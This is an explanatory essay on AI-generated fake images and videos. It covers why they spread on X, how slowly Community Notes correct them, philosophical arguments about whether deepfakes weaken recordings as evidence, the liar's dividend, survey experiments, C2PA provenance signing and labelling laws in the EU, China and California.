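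The larger number of AI fakes explains why people encounter them more often and, as with the crying soldier clips, gives their makers more chances to go viral. But it can't explain a high virality share, which already accounts for the number of posts.

AI fakes may also fit the news better, since their makers don't have to find old footage that resembles the event. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that, apart from some conspiracy theories, the topics of the AI fakes closely followed the news. The most common story, in 30 of the 112 items, was an invented government announcement of new charges or limits on personal freedom. In many, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, seemed to announce something unpopular, such as a tax on Christmas decorations. Many used nearly the same template, so a maker could produce another whenever a new grievance made the news.

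However, fact-checkers choose claims about matters of public debate, so the fakes they checked were almost certain to match the news. The pattern was weaker on X, where Drolsbach and colleagues classed 39 percent of the AI-generated posts as political, against 47 percent of the other misleading posts. Topicality probably explains why some fakes succeed, but it is unlikely to explain why synthetic media spreads further on average.

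Spectacle may matter more. In October 2026 Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, examined a video of a ship disappearing under an enormous wave. Few people are ever in a position to film such a scene, but a generator can produce one without a camera. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that copies of the video had been online since at least March, labeled as AI-generated. Somebody later posted it on X, and viewers took it for real. A clip can therefore attract an audience while labeled as AI-generated and then deceive people once somebody reposts it without the label.

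Researchers have not measured spectacle directly. The nearest evidence comes from Drolsbach and colleagues, who found that less believable posts tended to get more likes and impressions. Unbelievable pictures may be more striking, or people may be happier to like something that is obviously a joke.

That second possibility has better support. In the same study, 19 percent of the AI-generated posts were about entertainment, compared with 10 percent of the others, and the AI-generated posts were more often positive. People who enjoy a picture of the pope in a puffer jacket have no reason to check it before liking it. When the researchers adjusted for topic, tone, media and account, the advantage in likes fell from 48 to 19 percent, so these differences seem to account for more than half of it. The advantage in reposts hardly changed, which suggests that people repost AI fakes for some other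 reason, or that "entertainment" is too broad a label to capture the reason.

Feeds could then turn those likes into reach. Platforms rank posts partly by engagement, and a like takes less effort than a reply. Chrysidis and colleagues constructed an index to see which kind of engagement each category attracted:

E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of a post's figure lies above or below that month's average. Taking the logarithm reduces the influence of the largest values. A post with average reposts and replies but likes one standard deviation above average scores −2. AI-generated posts had lower typical scores than miscaptioned ones, meaning that people liked them without saying much about them, while miscaptioned posts set off more argument.

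A feed that weighted likes heavily would therefore favour AI-generated posts over miscaptioned ones. This is an inference, because neither study examined X's ranking system. If the system weighted replies much more than likes, the same pattern would put AI-generated posts at a disadvantage.

### Whether slow correction explains the gap

AI fakes also go uncorrected for longer, which gives them more time to spread. In CONVEX, the first note on an AI-generated video typically came about two hours later than on a miscaptioned one. The gap was wider for images, where the first note typically came after 11.7 hours on AI-generated ones and 8.5 hours on edited ones.

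But *Needs More Ratings* (2026), which proposes a faster way of choosing which notes to show, cites findings that notes have historically become visible after roughly 80 percent of a post's engagement. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours to the first note and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. Nearly 88 percent of the notes never got enough ratings for a verdict.

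By a rough calculation, a 2.2-hour delay in a note's appearance would add only about 1.4 percent to a post's total engagement, far less than the 16 percent advantage in reposts. The calculation assumes that engagement fades at a constant rate and that 80 percent of it comes before a note appears at 16.3 hours. That time combines the median wait of 9.1 hours for a first note on a miscaptioned video with 7.2 hours for the verdict. The delay would raise the share to 84 percent. The calculation also assumes that a visible note cuts later engagement by a third, the top of the range that Twitter found in its own early tests. An analysis after the full launch, which Chrysidis and colleagues cite, found no significant reduction in engagement from the notes, in which case the delay would add nothing.

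Slow correction is therefore unlikely to be a major cause of the gap. People may be slow to correct a fake, such as a picture of a restaurant that doesn't exist, because of the same indifference that leads them to like it without arguing about it.

Correction may also be getting quicker. People on X now often ask the chatbot Grok about a post long before a note appears. According to *Asking Grok*, somebody had done so for 86 percent of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, although many of the questions were jokes or casual chat. Requests to verify a claim came a median of six hours after the post. Since late 2025, X has also let AI accounts write notes. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, counted 27 enrolled accounts in *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

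AI accounts can shorten only the wait for a first note, because human raters still decide whether to show it. *Better with Experience* (2026) found a median of six to seven hours between a health post and its first note, depending on the medium, and about as long again between the note and a verdict. Even if AI accounts had written every note within minutes, readers would still have waited more than six hours to see it.

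## Whether fabricated footage changes the kind of problem

If fakes only became more numerous or spread further, misinformation would be a bigger problem of the same kind. It would become a different kind of problem if people could no longer use recordings for something they once could. The use most at risk is settling disputes. When a powerful person denied having said something, a tape could prove otherwise, even if the person who made it was unknown or disliked. If tapes can no longer do that, people have lost a form of proof, even if no fake fools anyone.

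The main arguments that fabricated footage will change the kind of problem misinformation poses date from 2019 and 2020, when most deepfakes were poor. They were predictions about the effects of a technology that had not yet arrived.

### A check on what people say

Most of what people know comes from what others tell them. Trusting others is reasonable partly because people who lie, or who talk confidently about things they don't understand, risk their reputations. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings make this risk much greater because they act as a "backstop", a last check on claims about what happened.

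Recordings sometimes correct a particular lie. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released a recording she had made on her phone. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he heard his own voice only through his body, but he soon had to resign. Rini thinks recordings matter even more because they discourage lying, since people who know that a camera may have been running have a reason to be honest about public events. She suspects that lying has become rarer as a result, but she has no measurements to show it.

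Rini compares photographs with paintings to explain how this check could fail. In Berlin she saw Leo von Klenze's painting of a ruined temple at Agrigento in Sicily. She had visited the site, and the painting looked wrong to her. A photograph later showed that Klenze had painted an impossible view. A painting, like a spoken report, is only as reliable as the person who made it, whereas a photograph can show things the photographer never noticed. Rini fears that a few public disputes over recordings will teach people to treat all recordings like paintings, as one person's word, which would make them a poor check on anyone else's.

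Photographs have been open to doctoring since the 1840s and people still mostly trust each other, which is an obvious objection to the claim that fabricated footage is a new kind of problem. Rini's best answer is that people could check photographs against video. In 2019, for example, a journalist doubted a picture that seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a rally, and looked for a video. Photoshop may already have turned photographs into something like hearsay without much harm, because people could ask for the footage. Rini told Axios for *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that "we're falling down one ledge at a time" and that she could not see another ledge below video.

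She also points out that people used to be able to ask for a second recording. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter's arm, and said that no camera had caught it. Reporters found two videos from different angles, which settled the question because nobody could have faked two matching videos overnight. Someone who can easily fake one clip can also fake the second angle, or release a dozen contradictory versions until people stop trying to work out which is true.

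### How much a clip tells a viewer

Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information a video carries. Harris explains the idea in *Real Fakes* (2022) with Fallis's example of two snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have similar colouring. Predators can take the colouring as a sign of venom, but it is a weaker sign where king snakes are common, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

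The same reasoning applies to a video of a politician taking a bribe. How much it should change a viewer's mind depends on how much likelier such a video is if the bribe happened than if it did not. In odds:

odds after seeing the video = odds before × (chance of such a video if it happened ÷ chance of such a video if it did not)

Suppose a viewer starts out thinking the odds of a bribe are 1 to 100. Suppose also that if the bribe happened, there is a 50 percent chance somebody filmed it and released the video. The numbers in the table are invented.

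| Chance of a convincing fake if there was no bribe | How much likelier the video is if the bribe happened | Probability of a bribe after seeing the video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,000 times | 91% |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 83% |
| 2.5% | 20 times | 17% |

In the top row the odds go from 1 in 100 to 10 to 1, so the viewer should believe the video. In the bottom row they rise only to 1 to 5. The video is evidence there too, since it makes the bribe about 17 times more probable, but the viewer should still think the politician is probably innocent. The viewer's eyesight is the same in both cases, and the video may be genuine in both.

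If two clips are each 20 times more likely to exist if the bribe happened than if it didn't, and different people made them independently, the pair is 400 times more likely. The probability that the bribe happened then rises to 80 percent. If one person could have faked both, the second clip adds very little evidence.

The middle row shows why some philosophers are less worried. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes probably make false positives more common but argues that the threat may still be negligible. The argument draws on research into animal signals, which still work even though some animals cheat. Doubling the chance of a fake lowers the viewer's confidence by eight percentage points, while multiplying it by 50 reverses the viewer's conclusion. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much deepfakes increase the chance of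 a fake, which nobody has measured.

Harris argues that deepfakes can undermine what people know from video even when no relevant fake exists. He imagines a genuine video of a politician using a slur, released shortly before an election, when the politician's opponents had been about to fake one. Viewers who believe the video are right, but they could easily have believed a fake instead. But the mere possibility of a fake cannot be enough to destroy knowledge, or nobody could learn anything from a photograph or from another person's word. Harris concludes that the threat depends on how likely fakes are to exist in a given setting. A video of a politician saying a platitude is still good evidence, because hardly anyone would bother to fake it. Easily made fakes do the most damage to trust in footage of scandals, atrocities and crimes, which somebody has a reason to invent.

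Fallis adds that people who know about fakes may stop forming beliefs from videos. They would avoid some errors but also miss true information.

### The liar's dividend

Rini and Fallis are mainly concerned with viewers, whereas *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) considers how guilty people can exploit viewers' doubts. Chesney and Citron expect the liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing a genuine recording as fake, to grow as the public learns how convincing fakes can be.

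A person caught on a real recording can dismiss it as fake without making a fake or having any technical skill, as long as the audience finds the excuse plausible. When convincing fakes were almost impossible to make, a person caught on tape who said "that isn't me" sounded desperate. Once innocent people appear in fake videos, they will truthfully say the same thing, and the denial alone will not distinguish them from the guilty. Public warnings about deepfakes can make the excuse more plausible. Chesney and Citron's point therefore complicates the usual advice to teach people to be suspicious. The experiments on labels and media literacy have already shown that encouraging suspicion can lower belief in true items.

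### Trust in people and rules

Habgood-Coote thinks Rini has misunderstood why people were right to trust recordings. She contrasts evidence that people see for themselves with evidence that depends on one other person's honesty. Habgood-Coote says much knowledge depends on neither. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on people they could not name, who designed, made and maintained it. Recordings work the same way. A news photograph deserves trust because photographers and editors follow rules and punish those who break them, as newspapers did when they turned "faker" into an insult.

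On this view, a deceptive deepfake is another broken rule, like a false caption or a slowed-down clip. Deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable, but recordings were never as reliable as eyesight. Habgood-Coote also correctly observes that Fallis's argument describes only a change of degree, but the table shows that a large enough change of degree can make conclusive evidence inconclusive.

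The table also supports Habgood-Coote's main claim. Suppose a careful news agency stops 49 of every 50 convincing fakes and publishes all the genuine footage it receives. The chance that it publishes a fake bribe video is then 2.5 percent divided by 50, or 0.05 percent, and the top row again describes its viewers' situation. Good rules can restore the value of footage even if viewers get no better at spotting fakes.

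But the viewer is then relying on the agency. Habgood-Coote acknowledges that Rini would see ranking videos by the reliability of their sources as an admission that videos have changed. Habgood-Coote replies that testimony may not need an outside check, because people can test one source against another. That often works for large public events, but it is less useful to a reporter alone in a room with an official who denies everything. Rini notes, crediting the point to Daniel Saunders, that phone videos of police brutality have let Black Americans confront a public that did not believe them. People without an established reputation lose the most if viewers trust a video only as much as they trust its source.

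The history is weaker support than it first appears. Habgood-Coote's examples are mostly still photographs, and the staged war films needed actors, soldiers or at least a film company. They show that trust survived cheap fake photographs while realistic video remained expensive, but they cannot show what happens when both are cheap. Rini told New Philosopher that the price had changed. Hollywood studios could already fake video, but now ordinary people can do it to ordinary targets.

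Habgood-Coote's description of the technology is also out of date, since a faker no longer needs many pictures of the target or a skilled impersonator. The proposal to take down open-source tools and close forums might have made fakes rarer in 2023, but it would do much less now that people have copies of the models.

### Whether recordings had a special job

Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, argues that Fallis treats all deepfakes alike. If a successful documentary used a deepfaked Franklin Roosevelt to re-enact things Roosevelt really did, viewers would learn true things from it, even if its copies came to rival the original footage in number. Deepfakes also would not harm a viewer in London if they circulated only on servers in Antarctica, or showed an obscure Moldovan actor the viewer had never heard of.

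These examples show that the number of fakes is a poor measure of harm, as Harris also says, but they do not change the case of the bribe video. Nobody releases a labelled re-enactment of a bribe that might decide an election, and the viewer's doubt depends on how easily someone could have faked that scene.

Sorell's objection to Rini is stronger. In one example, Adam leaves a voicemail saying that he is working late when he is in a bar. The message records the lie itself, but it hardly restrains him if the listener is a casual acquaintance who won't check. If the police stop him for drunk driving outside the bar, CCTV may make him more honest, but mainly because the police can investigate and punish him. Most everyday talk is too trivial for anyone to seek out a recording. Sorell concludes that recordings matter in disputes, such as criminal trials and journalists' exposures of wrongdoing,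 and not as a support for honesty in general.

This narrows Rini's claim considerably, and probably rightly, since she offers no evidence that cameras made people more truthful. But it leaves in place the use of recordings that matters most here, as evidence for courts and investigative reporters, who deal with the kind of event that somebody has a motive to fake. As Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* points out, a wrongdoer could also manufacture footage to frame somebody else.

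Sorell also doubts that recordings ever settled disputes about what happened. Millions of people watched live television coverage of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, yet many Trump supporters later denied or reinterpreted what it showed. Rini's favourite example is the tape that ended Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, but Sorell notes that most Americans then followed a few news outlets that agreed on the facts. Today's audience is divided, so even an undisputed tape might not bring down a president. Still, the Capitol footage helped prosecutors, whom Sorell credits with using recordings as corroboration under proper legal safeguards.

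Sorell also lists what a political deepfake needs to work, including knowledge of undecided voters, good timing and access to the media those voters use. Cheap generators supply none of these, but they do make it easy to produce a fake, which Sorell considered out of reach for most people in 2022. So the list is still a good reason to doubt that fakes will swing elections, but it offers little help in deciding how far to trust a recording.

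### What experiments have found

In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested how viewers were affected by the BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. They showed a representative sample of 2,005 people either a 4-second clip with the insult, a 26-second clip, or the full video, in which the impersonator reveals the trick. They then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit". Sorell reports the results.

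| Version | Yes | Don't know | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, no reveal | 14.9% | about 35% | about 50% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

The unlabelled clips did not deceive more people than the full video did, though some of those who answered "yes" after seeing the reveal may have thought Obama had used the word on another occasion. The clips did leave eight or nine percentage points more people unsure, and Vaccari and Chadwick found that this uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media. The study had no group that saw no video, so the difference in uncertainty may have arisen because the reveal removed doubts people already had. It is also unclear whether trusting social media news a little less is a mistake.

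Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend directly in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read a made-up response from the politician, who in some versions falsely called the story fake. Some of these false denials were designed to make people unsure what was true, and others to rally supporters against the politician's enemies. Both kinds raised support for the politician more than apologising or keeping quiet did. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media.

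A simple denial helped politicians against written reports, which set a journalist's word against theirs, but did little against footage. This suggests that recordings had a special power to settle disputes, contrary to Sorell, and that they kept it through years of publicity about deepfakes, contrary to the more alarming predictions. However, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the experiments before convincing video generators were widely available. Participants who dismissed the denial were probably right to, because few people could then have faked such footage. Repeating the experiments with people who have used Sora or Veo would be a much better test of Rini's prediction.

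### Genuine recordings called fake

In 2023, Tesla's lawyers resisted questions about recorded statements Elon Musk had made on the safety of its driver-assistance software, arguing that famous people are often the subject of deepfakes. The judge called this reasoning deeply troubling, partly because it would let any public figure disown anything they had said in public.

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people attended the rally and many filmed it, so the claim was easy to refute. In September 2025 a video showed somebody throwing a bag from an upstairs window of the White House. Trump suggested that it was AI-generated, although his staff had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

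People also sincerely doubt genuine footage. During the war with Iran in March 2026, social media users decided that a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was AI-generated because he seemed to have six fingers, and some concluded that he was dead. He posted a new video from a café and showed his hands. Some users called that one fake as well, whereas in the Lewandowski case a second recording ended the argument.

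These cases show that people make the excuse, but not that it usually works. The attempts journalists report are the ones that failed because somebody could prove the recording genuine. A successful denial would look like an unresolved dispute, and nobody can count how many of those involve real recordings. The failed attempts also mostly concern public events with many witnesses, whereas a secret recording of two people in a room, like the one Fukuda's accuser made, has no other witnesses to confirm it.

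### Signing real footage

If viewers cannot tell real footage by looking, the camera can attach a provenance record, which is signed data that states a file's origin and later changes. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, and many products show the records to viewers as "Content Credentials".

1. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, in the camera. It also issues a certificate vouching for a matching public key, which anybody may know.
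2. When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes. It combines this with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the bundle with the private key.
3. If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software lists the changes, calculates a new fingerprint, signs the new record and keeps the old one.
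4. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the record. It uses the public key to check the signature, and then checks that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

Altering the picture changes its fingerprint, and a forger cannot sign the new one without the camera's private key. Faking signed footage would therefore be difficult and expensive, as faking film once was. Because the record doesn't depend on the reputation of the person filming, an unknown bystander with a signing camera could offer evidence that an official would find hard to dismiss. The viewer still has to trust the manufacturer, so Habgood-Coote's point about people and rules applies too.

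The signing system can fail at the camera. In 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. Someone could also use a signing camera to film a fake playing on a good screen. The signature doesn't verify captions either, so a signed video of last year's flood can still carry a false caption, though the recorded date may reveal that it is false.

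A more common problem is that the record disappears. Many platforms discard attached data when they compress an upload, and a screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without the record. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its record intact to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in the video's description. C2PA's answer is to put an invisible watermark in the picture, which software can use to look up a stored copy of the record. This works only if the watermark survives and somebody keeps the copy.

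Most genuine footage has never had a camera record because the phones and cameras that made it could not create one, so the lack of a record is almost no evidence of fakery. In the bottom row of the bribe table, an ordinary video leaves the probability at 17 percent. Assuming that fakes never carry a valid record, learning that this video has none would lower the probability to 16.5 percent if only 1 percent of genuine videos had records, and to 0.2 percent if 99 percent did.

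Widespread signing would therefore make unsigned fakes much less credible, but also genuine footage from cheap or old phones. People filming abuses in poor countries would be among the last to get signing cameras. Some would also have good reason to remove the record of time, place and device, which could help the authorities find them.

### Laws that require marks on synthetic media

Lawmakers have mostly focused on marking fakes. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Those who use a generator to make a deep fake, which the Act defines broadly, must disclose that it is artificial, though the duties are lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but EU negotiators agreed to give companies with generators already on the market until 2 December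 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

China has required synthetic media to carry both visible labels and hidden data in the file since September 2025. Platforms there must check for the hidden data and flag suspected synthetic posts. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of AI generators to embed hidden disclosures and to offer a free tool for detecting them.

How much marking helps depends on whether deceivers comply. Suppose that marks exposed nine out of ten fake bribe videos. An unmarked video would then be 200 times as likely to appear if the bribe had happened as if it had not, instead of 20 times, and the viewer in the bottom row could raise the probability from 17 to 67 percent. But the person most likely to fake a bribe can run an open-source model with the marking removed. If the forger does this while everybody else obeys the law, the viewer's probability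 stays at 17 percent, and a viewer who takes the lack of a mark as a sign of authenticity is worse off than before.

California is also trying to increase the supply of signed footage. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find in a file and must not knowingly remove it. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must let users add provenance data to their footage. Devices made before then can still produce unsigned footage.
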